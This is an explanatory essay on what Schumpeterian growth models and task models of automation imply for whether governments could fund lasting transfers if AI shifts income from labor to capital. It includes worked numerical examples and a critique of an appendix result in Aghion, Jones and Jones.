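# What Schumpeterian growth models predict about redistribution under advanced automation

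## Growth, rents and transfers: the background

In Schumpeterian growth models, firms innovate to win temporary monopoly profits, then lose those profits to the next innovator. Economists use these models to explain why countries keep getting richer. Task models of automation describe how income moves from wages to capital as machines take over work. Both bear on whether the state could tax enough to fund large transfers year after year if artificial intelligence made an economy much richer while workers received a smaller share of its income.

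A hypothetical country of 1,000 people produces $100 million worth of goods and services a year. Workers receive $60 million of this, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software, patents) receive $40 million. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, which raises $18 million and $8 million, or $26 million in total. It has already committed $20 million to schools, pensions, courts and other spending. That leaves $6 million, or $6,000 per person.

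Now AI doubles production to $200 million, and the workers' share drops from 60 to 40 percent. Wages still rise, to $80 million. At the old tax rates the government collects $48 million. If its other spending stays at $20 million, it can pay everyone $28,000 a year. But schools and pensions tend to cost more in a richer country, and if other spending doubles along with production, only $8,000 per person remains. That is more dollars than before, but a smaller share of average income, which has risen from $100,000 to $200,000.

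### Output, shares and tax bases

The $100 million in the example is the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services it produces in a year. Every dollar of it becomes somebody's income, so statisticians can also calculate the total by adding up incomes. They call this measure gross domestic income.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If the thousand people work a million hours in total, productivity is $100 an hour, and productivity growth of 2 percent raises it to $102 the next year. Enflo and Hassler (2025), in *From stagnation to sustained growth*, a popular account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, put growth in many industrialised countries at almost 2 percent a year since the early nineteenth century, which is enough to double income over a working life. At 7 percent, income would double in about ten years. American productivity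 figures show no such growth so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compared the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, and 2.1 percent is also the average rate since 1947.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. In the example, the labor share falls from 60 percent before AI to 40 percent after, and the capital share rises from 40 to 60 percent. Real figures depend on what statisticians count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a labor share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work. The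 Commerce Department's measure divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. On that measure, workers received 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half of US income. Anyone using a labor share in a budget calculation should check which measure it is, because a difference of three percentage points of GDP would substantially change the estimated tax base.

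The U.S. labor share began falling before AI, so these lows should not be read as its effect. The share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

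There is also a more mechanical reason for caution, because the labor share falls when prices rise faster than pay, even if machines take over no tasks. The share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor cost per unit in American business rose 1.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the price of business output rose 4.7 percent. That cut the share by about 3 percent of its level.

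A tax base is the income, spending or wealth on which the government levies a tax. In the example's first year, wages are 60 percent of GDP, so a 30 percent tax on them raises 18 percent of GDP. The transfer share, b, is the yearly cost of a transfer program divided by GDP. Paying $6,000 to each of 1,000 people costs $6 million, so with a GDP of $100 million, b is 6 percent.

### Normal returns, innovation rents and pure rents

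The capital share combines kinds of income that respond to taxes in very different ways. One is innovation rent, the profit an innovator earns from a temporary monopoly, before subtracting the cost of the research. Suppose a firm spends 100 on research and a year later earns 130 from the resulting product, after paying for the labor, materials and equipment used to make it. A patent keeps rivals from copying the product, so the firm can charge more than it costs to make. The whole 130 is innovation rent.

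Suppose also that investors could have earned 10 on the same 100 elsewhere, at similar risk. That 10 is the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. The firm therefore needs 110 back. It gets 130, so 20 is pure rent, which is income above the normal return after all costs, including research.

| Part of the 130 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recovery of research spending | 100 |
| Normal return | 10 |
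| Pure rent | 20 |

Korinek and Lockwood draw the same line between normal returns and rents in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, because a tax on rents has no efficiency cost while a tax on normal returns discourages investment. In the example, if the government takes half of the pure rent, the firm keeps 120, which is more than the 110 it needs, and the research goes ahead. If the government takes half of the whole innovation rent, the firm keeps only 65 after spending 100, so the research does not go ahead.

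A tax on accounting profit, the 30 left after research spending, falls somewhere in between. The firm will still go ahead at any rate below two-thirds. A less profitable project that earns 112 has an accounting profit of 12, of which only 2 is pure rent, and it is no longer worth doing once the rate passes one-sixth. A rate between one-sixth and two-thirds therefore stops the second project but not the first, and a tax office that sees only total profits cannot easily tell them apart.

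The example so far assumed that the firm knew it would earn 130, but research often fails. If the firm had an 11 in 13 chance of earning 130 and otherwise earned nothing, its expected earnings would be 110 and its pure rent would average zero. A successful firm's accounts would still show an apparent pure rent of 20, which is really compensation for the risk it took. Korinek and Lockwood raise this as a practical obstacle to taxing rents. It matters for any plan to tax the profits of successful AI companies, because those profits don't include the losses of the companies that failed.

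Pure rent can also arise without research, and Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, spectrum rights and unique datasets as examples. Separating pure rent from the reward for research is easier in these cases, because the asset would exist whatever the tax.

### When a transfer is affordable

The arithmetic of the invented country fits in one line:

b ≤ τ₁s₁ + τ₂s₂ + … − e

Each τ is a tax rate, each s is the corresponding tax base as a share of GDP, and e is the government's existing spending commitments as a share of GDP. A transfer is affordable when its share of GDP is no larger than tax revenue minus those commitments, also as a share of GDP.

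Before AI, the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.20, or 6 percent of GDP. Afterwards, with other spending growing in step with the economy, it is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.20, or 4 percent. The government loses 2 percent of GDP because income has moved from a base taxed at 30 percent to one taxed at 20 percent. Raising the tax on capital income from 20 to a little over 23 percent would recover this revenue.

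Growth does not appear in the formula because every term is a share of GDP, but it affects what a government can afford when payments and other spending do not rise in step with GDP. A fixed payment of $6,000 a head is 6 percent of GDP before the doubling and 3 percent after it, so it becomes easier to afford without any change in the tax system. A payment set at 6 percent of average income does not. Existing commitments also differ, with some following prices and others, such as teachers' salaries, tending to follow wages. In the example, total wages rise by a third. If other spending did the same, it would reach about $26.7 million and leave roughly $21,300 a head. Much of the disagreement over whether AI could "pay for" a basic income comes from different assumptions about how payments and other spending will grow, which people often leave unstated.

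The closest published equation to the formula is the government budget constraint in Korinek and Lockwood's model. Each year, the transfer plus the capital the government carries into the next year equals the revenue from taxes on labor income, net capital income and consumption, plus a one-time levy on initial wealth, plus the government's own capital and the return on it. The formula follows from holding the government's capital constant, dropping the levy (it raises revenue only once, and the question is about lasting transfers), dividing by GDP and subtracting existing commitments. Their model leaves out these commitments because its government only pays transfers and holds capital.

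The remaining term is the return on capital that the government owns, which enters the sum as a base from which the state takes 100 percent. A public fund worth half of GDP and earning 4 percent would add 2 percent of GDP to the right-hand side, as much as was lost in the example when income moved from wages to capital.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever one believes about AI, but it leaves out how people respond to taxes. They may work or invest less when taxes go up, in which case s falls as τ rises. Bases can also overlap. A dollar of wages becomes a dollar of consumption when the worker spends it, so a country that taxes both may have bases that sum to well over 100 percent of GDP. Each tax does bring in its own revenue, but a higher wage tax leaves households with less to spend and so shrinks the consumption base. Governments can also exceed the limit for some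 years by borrowing, but they cannot count on this to fund a program meant to last.

### Two families of models

There are no past data on an economy transformed by AI, so its tax bases have to be estimated with models.

When Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt were students, the dominant account of growth was Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which a country grows by saving and accumulating capital. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so accumulation alone cannot sustain growth, and Solow relied on technical progress whose origin he did not explain. Joseph Schumpeter had pointed to innovation, and in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he described creative destruction, the process by which innovations displace old technologies, but he left no growth model. In *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, Aghion and Howitt (2023) recall building one in 1987 at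 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Aghion was a first-year assistant professor and Howitt a visitor. They published it in 1992.

Schumpeterian growth models rest on three ideas: innovations build on earlier innovations, the prospect of rents motivates innovators, and each new innovation makes an old one obsolete. The last two are in tension. A firm spends more on research the longer it expects to keep its lead, but more research everywhere shortens every firm's lead. In the model, the balance between these forces determines both the amount of research and the rate of growth. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion puts a political version of this tension at the center of the theory: innovators can later use the rents that rewarded them to keep new innovators out.

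In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave Aghion and Howitt half of the Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who had used historical sources to explain why growth became continuous from the Industrial Revolution onward, after it had repeatedly stalled in earlier centuries.

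The task models have a separate history. Joseph Zeira published an early one in 1998, in which output comes from many tasks and firms can automate a task once the technology exists and wages make the switch worthwhile. In a series of papers from the late 2010s, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks in which people initially have an advantage over machines, so that automation lowers the labor share while new tasks raise it again. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their main concern was how far the tasks that remain hard to automate would hold back economic growth.

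Neither family began as a theory of redistribution. Aghion and Howitt built the 1992 model to explain growth, and they could also use it to answer whether a free market does the right amount of research. Enflo and Hassler explain that the market can do too little or too much. Research may fall short because an outdated innovation remains useful to society, since its successor builds on it, but no longer earns its inventor anything. There may be too much research because a firm that improves a product only slightly may capture all of its rival's profit. The relevant policy is a research subsidy, and the model has no program that taxes one group to pay another.

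In his Nobel lecture, Aghion recommends protecting people from creative destruction through Danish-style "flexicurity", which lets jobs disappear while supporting the workers who lose them. This is insurance for people between jobs in an economy that still has jobs for them to move to. His recommendation is a policy judgment informed by the theory, and he does not derive it from the 1992 equations.

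Task models and Schumpeterian models supply different terms of the affordability formula. Task models give the split between wages and capital income as machines do more of the work. Schumpeterian models describe what part of capital income is innovation rent and how long any one firm can keep it. Tax rates and existing commitments are political choices, so economists have to add them separately to reach a conclusion about transfers.

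## How innovation rents arise and disappear in the Aghion–Howitt model

A government that wants to pay for a lasting transfer partly out of innovation rents needs to know how large those rents are across the whole economy and whether they last. Aghion and Howitt answer both questions in their 1992 article, *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, using a model that has one product and one monopolist at a time and can be solved by hand. Aghion, Jones and Jones restate the model in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* before adding AI to it, and the notation below mostly follows theirs. The numbers in the worked example are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

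### The monopolist's profit

Competitive firms make a final good from a single intermediate input. If x is the amount of the input and A is its quality, output is

y = Ax^α

Because the exponent α lies between 0 and 1, each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. One worker makes one unit of the input, so x is also the number of production workers. Only the firm with the latest patent can make the best version of the input.

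Final-good firms buy the input until the last unit adds only as much output as it costs, so the patent holder can sell more only by lowering its price. Its profit is highest when the price equals the wage divided by α. With α = 0.7, that price is 1.43 times what the input costs to make. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013) show in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory* that the resulting profit always equals (1−α)/α times the firm's wage bill, or 43 percent of the wage bill when α = 0.7.

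When α is 0.7, final-good firms pay 70 out of every 100 of final output for the input. Production workers get 49 of that, and the patent holder keeps 21 as profit. The model has no specified owner for the remaining 30, which economists usually treat as the return on something in fixed supply, such as land. The profit share is α(1−α), so it depends only on α, not on how often one monopolist replaces another.

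### What an innovation is worth

People can also do research. If n people do research with productivity λ, innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λn a year. Each innovation multiplies A by γ, here 1.2, and gives the monopoly to the newcomer, making the old input obsolete.

Let π be the monopolist's yearly profit and v the value of owning the patent, both divided by A so that they stay constant as the economy grows. An investor who owns the patent has to earn the interest rate r on its value. What the investor gets is the year's profit minus the expected loss from replacement, and that loss is the yearly rate of replacement, λn, times everything the patent is worth:

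rv = π − λnv

Solving for v gives

v = π/(r + λn)

A permanent monopoly would be worth π/r. The threat of replacement adds λn to the rate at which the investor discounts future profit. In the worked example, r is 5 percent and λn is 13.7 percent, so the patent is worth 27 percent as much as a permanent monopoly.

The average rent lasts 1/λn, or 7.3 years. Because success in research is random, half of all rents end within about five years, while a quarter last more than ten. A firm that has led for a decade is as likely to lose its lead next year as one that took over yesterday. This simplification leaves out anything an established firm might do to protect itself.

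### How many people do research

A person can earn the wage in production or try to become the next monopolist. Let ω be the wage divided by A. A year of research succeeds at rate λ, and a success yields a patent on a product γ times as good as today's, which is worth γv. People move between the two activities until they pay the same on average:

ω = λγv

Economists call this the arbitrage equation. The other condition is that everyone works somewhere, so x + n = L, where L is the workforce. Replacing v with π/(r + λn), and π with 43 percent of the wage bill, makes the wage cancel out and leaves one equation in n:

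r + λn = λγ × (1−α)/α × (L − n)

With L = 1, so that n is the share of the workforce doing research, and λ = 0.5, this becomes 0.05 + 0.5n = 0.257 × (1 − n). The solution is n ≈ 0.27, so about 27 percent of workers do research and 73 percent work in production.

The example has a far larger share of workers in research than real countries do, because research is the only way to obtain a monopoly in this economy and anyone can try it. The model is a better guide to how the quantities move together than to their sizes.

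Growth is the number of innovations per year times the size of each step:

g = λn × ln γ

Output grows by an average of 0.137 × 0.182, or 2.5 percent a year. It stays flat between innovations and jumps by 20 percent with each one.

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt work out how research responds to each parameter. Research rises with λ, γ and population size, and falls with the interest rate. It also falls with α, because a higher α makes the monopolist's customers more sensitive to price, which lowers its markup. A tax on the monopolist's profit works through the same equation, by lowering what a successful researcher expects to keep.

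In this model the current monopolist does no research because it would gain less from an innovation than an outsider would, while paying researchers the same wage. If the current patent is worth v and the next one 1.2v, an outsider who succeeds gains 1.2v, but the monopolist gains only 0.2v because the new patent replaces its old one. Aghion and Howitt later let monopolists do research, because ruling it out had led to a prediction about competition that data on British firms contradicted.

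### One firm's rent and the economy's total

When an innovator succeeds, the old leader's shareholders lose all their profit and the new leader earns 1.2 times that amount, so total profit in the economy rises by a fifth. Five-sixths of the new leader's profit therefore replaces profit the old leader was already earning. Aghion and Howitt call this replacement the business-stealing effect.

Business stealing can lead a free market to do too much research. Knowledge spillovers from each innovation to later ones have the opposite effect and can leave it doing too little. Which effect is larger depends on the parameters. In the worked example the spillover is larger, so moving from 27 to 30 percent of people in research would raise the present value of all future final output by about 10 percent.

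Some evidence on the size of business stealing comes from a 2016 study by Salome Baslandze, which Aghion, Jones and Jones describe. She studied how information technology affected innovation in the United States. The technology helped firms learn from one another, but it also made it easier for them to take one another's customers. She found that the second effect was large, and that productivity growth would have accelerated much more without it.

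For tax revenue, it is useful to compare an economy where firms replace each other faster with one where they compete harder on price. Suppose first that research becomes 50 percent more productive, with λ rising from 0.5 to 0.75. The average rent then lasts 4.5 years instead of 7.3, and a patent loses a third of its value. Total profit is still 21 percent of final output, because each new monopolist charges the same markup as the last. The amount of profit falls by about 2 percent at first, as some workers move from production to research, and then grows at 4.0 percent a year instead of 2.5.

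Profit is 21 percent of final output if the displaced firm closes for good, but lower if that firm stays open and offers the old input at cost. The old input is worse by a factor of 1.2 but costs only the wage, so a final-good firm will switch to it if the new one costs more than γ^(1/α), or 1.30, times the wage. The leader can no longer charge 1.43 times the wage, and its profit drops to 16 percent. Since successful innovation now pays less, fewer people do research and each leader stays in place longer.

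| Worked example | Average life of a rent | Profit, % of final output | Research wages, % of final output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.3 years | 21.0 | 18.5 | 2.5% |
| Research half as productive again | 4.5 years | 21.0 | 20.6 | 4.0% |
| Displaced firm keeps selling at cost | 10.6 years | 16.1 | 12.6 | 1.7% |

The length of a firm's lead is therefore a poor guide to how much profit there is to tax. In the table, rents last longest in the economy where they total the least. The table also shows faster growth where turnover is faster, a general result of the model that Aghion mentioned in his Nobel lecture when comparing Europe with the United States.

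A tax on only today's leading firms would lose half of its payers in about five years in the starting case, while a tax on monopoly profit in general would also apply to the firms that replace them. The holdings of a public fund that owned only today's leaders would likewise become worthless one by one, and the fund would have to buy shares in their successors to keep its income.

Imitation reduces total innovation rents, as price competition does, but it can also eliminate them. If rivals can copy the leading product immediately, its price falls to cost, so nobody profits from it or has a reason to do the research. If copying takes a few years, profit disappears when the copies arrive and does not return until the next innovation. Aghion, Jones and Jones expect AI to make copying easier, for instance by helping firms reverse-engineer products. They conjecture that inventors may then rely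 on secrecy instead of patents, because a patent publishes the idea. Secrecy would protect some of the profit, but it would also make the source of that profit harder for a tax office to see.

### How much of the profit is pure rent

The profit of 21 percent is an innovation rent, measured before the cost of research. In the starting case, research wages come to 18.5 percent of final output, which leaves 2.5 percent. (It equals the growth rate only by coincidence.)

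Even that remainder is, on average, a normal return on investment, not pure rent. Imagine an investor who owns every firm and pays for all the research. The patent is worth about 1.12 years of final output, so the 2.5 percent is a cash return of 2.3 percent on the investor's holdings. The holdings also grow in value by an average of 2.7 percent a year, which brings the total return to 5 percent, the same as the interest rate. The investor earns no more than this because anyone may do research, and people keep entering until the expected gain is gone.

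This result depends on free entry, which real industries often lack. Still, profits can be 21 percent of output while pure rent averages zero, so it would be a mistake to assume that a government could take the profit share without consequences.

National accountants count research as investment, so GDP in this economy would be final output plus research wages, or 118.5 for every 100 of final output. Profit is then 18 percent of GDP, and workers, including researchers, receive 57 percent.

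### Adding AI to the model

Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the model by splitting innovation into two stages. First, a new general-purpose technology arrives, such as the electric motor or the computer. Human researchers then have to invent the input that puts it to use. Each general-purpose technology arises as a by-product of experience with the previous one, not from targeted research, and new ones arrive at an average rate of μ a year. The extended model represents AI as an increase in μ.

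The economy therefore alternates between two phases. In phase 1 a new general technology has arrived and people search for the input that implements it, while the old monopolist goes on selling the old input. Phase 2 begins when somebody succeeds. There is nothing left to search for until the next general technology appears, so everyone works in production and the new monopolist is safe for the time being. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the value of the monopoly in each phase, the equations are

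rv₁ = π₁ − λnv₁

rv₂ = π₂ + μ(v₁ − v₂)

ω₁ = λγv₂

The v₁ equation is the one from the basic model. In phase 2 the monopolist earns π₂ and faces no rivals, but at rate μ a new general technology arrives and moves the economy back to phase 1, where its position is less secure. The third equation is the arbitrage condition, and it uses v₂ because a successful researcher starts out in phase 2. Putting them together gives

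ω₁ = λγ × [π₂ + μπ₁/(r + λn)] / (r + μ)

Growth is ln γ divided by the average length of a full cycle, which is 1/λn + 1/μ.

The chapter then considers what happens when AI makes μ rise without limit, and says that n "obviously" goes to zero. With no one doing the human stage, a cycle takes forever and growth stops. The chapter interprets this to mean that superintelligence would speed up creative destruction so much that nobody would invest in human research. Its main text and conclusion also give this as one reason very capable AI might slow growth.

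### Checking the limit

The conclusion does not follow from the equation. When μ becomes very large, π₂/(r + μ) shrinks to nothing and μ/(r + μ) approaches 1. That leaves

ω₁ = λγπ₁/(r + λn)

which is the arbitrage equation of the basic model. Research settles at 27 percent of the workforce in the worked example and growth at 2.5 percent, just as they were before anyone added AI. Solving the equation for values of μ along the way gives the same picture:

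| General technologies per year (μ) | Share of people in research during phase 1 | Average length of a cycle | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 12.3 years | 1.5% |
| 1 | 32% | 7.2 years | 2.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 7.3 years | 2.5% |
| Without limit | 27% | 7.3 years | 2.5% |

The argument is correct that the reward for human research falls when general technologies arrive faster, because the winner has a shorter safe period in phase 2. When μ is 0.1, that period lasts ten years on average, and during phase 1 most of the population tries to win it. As μ rises, the safe period shrinks toward zero and research falls, but only to the level in the basic model, because a new general technology does not take away the monopolist's customers. Only a new human-made input does that, and people still take years to invent one.

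In the paper's equations, the monopolist earns the profits of phase 1 as well as those of phase 2, and the phase 1 profits keep research going as μ grows. The paper's result would follow if the arrival of a general technology ended the monopolist's profit at once. Then v₂ would be π₂/(r + μ), which goes to zero as μ grows, and growth would end too because humans are still needed for the second stage.

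The authors do not appear to have corrected the point. The sentence is the same in the 2017 working paper and the published chapter. Margin notes in the copy on Charles Jones's website fix several other mistakes, including a wrong step in a proof about explosive growth that the economist Philip Trammell found, but there are none on the appendix. Trammell reviewed the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research. He praised it very highly, but also remarked on "unusually many typos and minor errors".

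The appendix ends with two remarks that limit its conclusion, one of which concerns the cost of raising μ. In the model, μ rises for free. If raising it costs money, nobody would pay to do so once human research had dried up, because a general technology is useless without the second stage. So μ would not rise without limit, and AI would not end growth. A footnote qualifies this, because AI might become so cheap that μ rises anyway. A reader can set aside both the remark and the footnote, since the printed equations do not imply that AI would end growth.

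The other, more important remark concerns the assumption that only people can carry out the second stage. According to the chapter, if AI can do that too, growth need not taper off and can become explosive again, as in the models in its main text.

### When machines make the whole innovation

A small change to the basic model shows what happens to rents in that case. Suppose machines produce complete innovations at rate μ, each of which replaces the current monopolist just as a human innovation would. People can still do research too. The monopolist now faces two sources of replacement, so the value of a patent is

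v = π/(r + λn + μ)

Here a higher μ does drive the value of a patent toward zero, and human research ends at a finite μ. With the same parameters as before, the share of people in research has halved to 14 percent by μ = 0.1, and human research stops once μ reaches 0.207, when machines produce an innovation roughly every five years.

Growth continues because machines keep innovating, and its rate is now (λn + μ) × ln γ. Each additional machine innovation displaces about two-thirds of a human one, so the total still rises. Growth is 2.5 percent without machines, 3.1 percent at μ = 0.1, and 3.8 percent at the point where human research stops. Beyond that point, it rises in proportion to μ. This version matches the paper's verbal description, in which innovations follow one another so quickly that human research is no longer profitable, but it has the opposite implication for growth.

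In this variant, growth is steady for any fixed μ and becomes explosive only if μ keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that good ideas may become harder to find as people use up the easier ones, and a machine would face that problem too. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review a range of models and conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one by itself.

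When human research ends, everyone works in production. Wages relative to productivity drop by 9 percent because the former researchers now compete for production jobs. Growth is faster, so wages overtake their old path after about seven and a half years. The labor share of GDP falls from 57 to 49 percent because workers lose their income from research, even though no machine has taken over a production task.

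Profit is still 21 percent of final output if the owners of the machines can patent what the machines invent. In the original model, most of that profit went to research wages, and the rest was a normal return. If the machines' innovations cost nothing, the whole 21 percent is pure rent, and the government could tax it without reducing the number of innovations. This makes it a much better tax base for a transfer program than the same 21 percent in the original model.

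The weak point is the assumption that machine research is free, because running AI systems takes chips and electricity. If many companies can run them, each will spend more on computing as long as the expected profit exceeds the cost, as human researchers did with their time. Competition would then turn the pure rent into payments to chip makers and power companies. If only a few companies can build machines of that quality, they keep some of the 21 percent as pure rent, and how much depends on how hard they compete.

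## How automating tasks moves income from labor to capital

In the last version of the Aghion–Howitt model above, machines took over research while people kept every production job, and the labor share of GDP still fell from 57 to 49 percent. In task models, machines take over production work too.

### Zeira's model

In Zeira's 1998 model, one unit of capital does the work of one worker in any task for which someone has invented a machine. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues present in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, total output is

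Y = AK^β L^(1−β)

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the general level of technology and β is the automated share.

With this formula, buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task, whatever the task costs. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks and all tasks matter equally, 40 percent of spending goes to the owners of machines. The capital share therefore equals the automated share of tasks, β. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the labor share from 60 to 40 percent, the same change as in the invented country of 1,000 people.

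Automation also speeds up growth, because part of the extra output is invested in machines, which now contribute more to production. In the long run, the growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by 1−β. If A grows 1.2 percent a year, output per worker grows 2 percent a year when β is 0.4 and 3 percent when β is 0.6.

Both predictions fit history badly. Firms have been automating work since the Industrial Revolution, yet the growth rate and capital share in the United States were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Economists therefore looked for something that offsets the effects of automation.

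### When scarce tasks hold output back

Aghion and colleagues trace one such force to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Zeira's formula corresponds to σ = 1. When σ is below 1, buyers cannot easily replace one task with another, so when machines make a task cheaper, they buy only a little more of it and spend less on it in total. The economist William Baumol described this result in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while spending moved toward services whose productivity grew slowly.

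The split of income follows from how much each task receives. If firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks, each gets K/β units. Each of the remaining tasks gets L/(1−β) workers. Spending on a task is proportional to its quantity raised to the power ρ, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Multiplying the number of tasks on each side by the spending per task gives

capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

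With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is (β/(1−β))² divided by capital per worker. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the squared term from 0.44 to 2.25, about fivefold, so capital per worker must also rise about fivefold to keep the income shares unchanged.

Suppose there are two units of capital per worker at the start:

| | β | Capital per worker | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
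|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 2 | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| More automation, same capital | 0.6 | 2 | 53% | 129 | 74 |
| More automation, five times the capital | 0.6 | 10.1 | 18% | 225 | 225 |

In the second row, the economy is 29 percent richer and wages are 26 percent lower. The third row has the same technology but a much larger stock of machines, and workers have gained as much as everyone else. If capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year, getting from the second row to the third would take 82 years. At that growth rate, firms could raise the automated share by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year without lowering the labor share.

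The example starts with a capital share of 18 percent, lower than in real economies, because firms in this model automate a task only if a machine costs less than a worker. That condition keeps the capital share below β. If β were 0.4 and the capital share were 40 percent, a machine would cost as much as a worker, so no firm would gain from automating another task. The fivefold factor is the same for any starting point.

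Improvements in AI can therefore push the labor share in either direction. Automating a task that people used to do raises β and lowers the labor share, while improving a system at an already automated task works like adding capital, which raises the labor share when σ is below 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines improved without limit but took over no new tasks, the labor share would rise toward 100 percent, which they note is the opposite of the recent trend, especially in the industries that have automated most.

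Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which automation runs at exactly the pace that keeps the labor and capital shares constant for 150 years, while other technology improves by 2 percent a year. Growth speeds up throughout, so a stable labor share does not imply stable growth. In another simulation, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without any, and the capital share rises and falls accordingly. Aghion and colleagues describe that pattern as at least superficially similar to the recent American record of a high capital share and slow growth.

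### Why labor can keep two-thirds of income

In a more surprising simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The fraction of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero, but labor's share of income settles at about two-thirds.

A version with σ = 0.5 shows how this happens. Each year firms automate 1 percent of the tasks that people still do, so the same workforce supplies 1 percent more of each remaining task. Capital grows by 2 percent a year, so each automated task gets 2 percent more. The quantity of an automated task relative to a human one therefore rises by 1 percent a year, and with σ = 0.5, spending on each automated task relative to each human one falls by 1 percent. This offsets the growing number of automated tasks per human task. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks are still needed, and their prices keep rising relative to the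 prices of automated tasks.

The two-thirds depends on the numbers. In the long run the capital share is ((growth rate + depreciation rate) / investment rate) when σ = 0.5. If investment is 21 percent of output and capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, the results are:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth per year | Capital share | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 67% |
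| 2% | 4% | 43% | 57% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% | 38% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is an exception that Restrepo worked out and Aghion and colleagues report in a footnote. When automation is fast enough, investment cannot supply machines as quickly as firms find uses for them. Machines become the scarce input, and their owners receive nearly all income. The labor share then goes to zero even though some tasks always require people.

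Aghion and colleagues also assume in the simulation that automation is the only kind of technical progress. They call this a shortcoming, since machines also improve at tasks they already do, and with both kinds of progress growth would generally not be steady. The result shows that near-complete automation and a high labor share can coexist. Whether they will depends on the speed of automation, which Aghion and colleagues assume because, they write, economists do not yet know enough to model it.

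### New tasks and the direction of research

The speed of automation depends partly on what inventors find profitable. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) let researchers choose between automating an existing task and inventing a new one in which people start with an advantage over machines. This combines a task model with the central idea of Schumpeterian growth theory, that people do research for profit.

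Suppose machines do 40 of an economy's 100 tasks and people do the other 60. Researchers automate ten more tasks, while other researchers invent ten new tasks for people, which replace the ten oldest automated ones. Machines still do 40 tasks and people still do 60, although a sixth of the workforce has changed jobs. The new tasks also make workers more productive, so their productivity keeps pace with a growing capital stock, and labor's and capital's shares of income stay constant.

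Wages keep research on automation and research on new tasks in balance. Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $60 when a machine does. An inventor who automates it can earn up to $40. As firms automate more tasks, demand for labor falls, and so do wages. If the worker's cost drops to $80, the same invention can earn at most $20. New tasks become more profitable because the labor to do them is cheaper. Researchers then switch to inventing new tasks, which raises wages and makes automation more profitable again.

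This correction can fail. If the machine costs $5, automation saves $95 at the old wage and $75 at the lower one, so the lower wage barely discourages it. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that when capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task. Otherwise, there is a stable path on which automation and new tasks advance together. Stable labor and capital shares do not protect every worker, though. In a version of the model with different skill levels, inequality rises during transitions, whether faster automation or new tasks cause them.

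AI could weaken the correction in another way. The model assumes that people have an advantage in new work. If a general AI system can learn a new task as soon as a person can, inventing the task no longer creates work for people.

### Rising wages as the cause of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo study how an economy returns to balance after a shock. In *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2022) ask whether ordinary growth, without an outside shock, could explain the long fall in labor's share of American income.

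The model economy has many products, each made by one firm with permanent rights to it. Firms use low-skill and high-skill workers, and in firms with an automation technology, machines can replace the low-skill workers. Researchers can invent new products or automate existing ones. New products raise everyone's wages, and higher low-skill wages make automation profitable. In an automated firm, the number of machines per low-skill worker rises proportionally more than the low-skill wage. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and low-skill workers were 2, a 10 percent increase in the low-skill wage would raise machines per low-skill worker by 21 percent.

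At first low-skill wages are low, so firms automate little and most research goes into new products. As wages rise, the share of research devoted to automation grows. The gap between high-skill and low-skill pay widens, the labor share falls, and low-skill wages may drop for a time. Eventually the split of research between automation and new products stabilizes, and low-skill wages grow again, but more slowly than high-skill wages and GDP.

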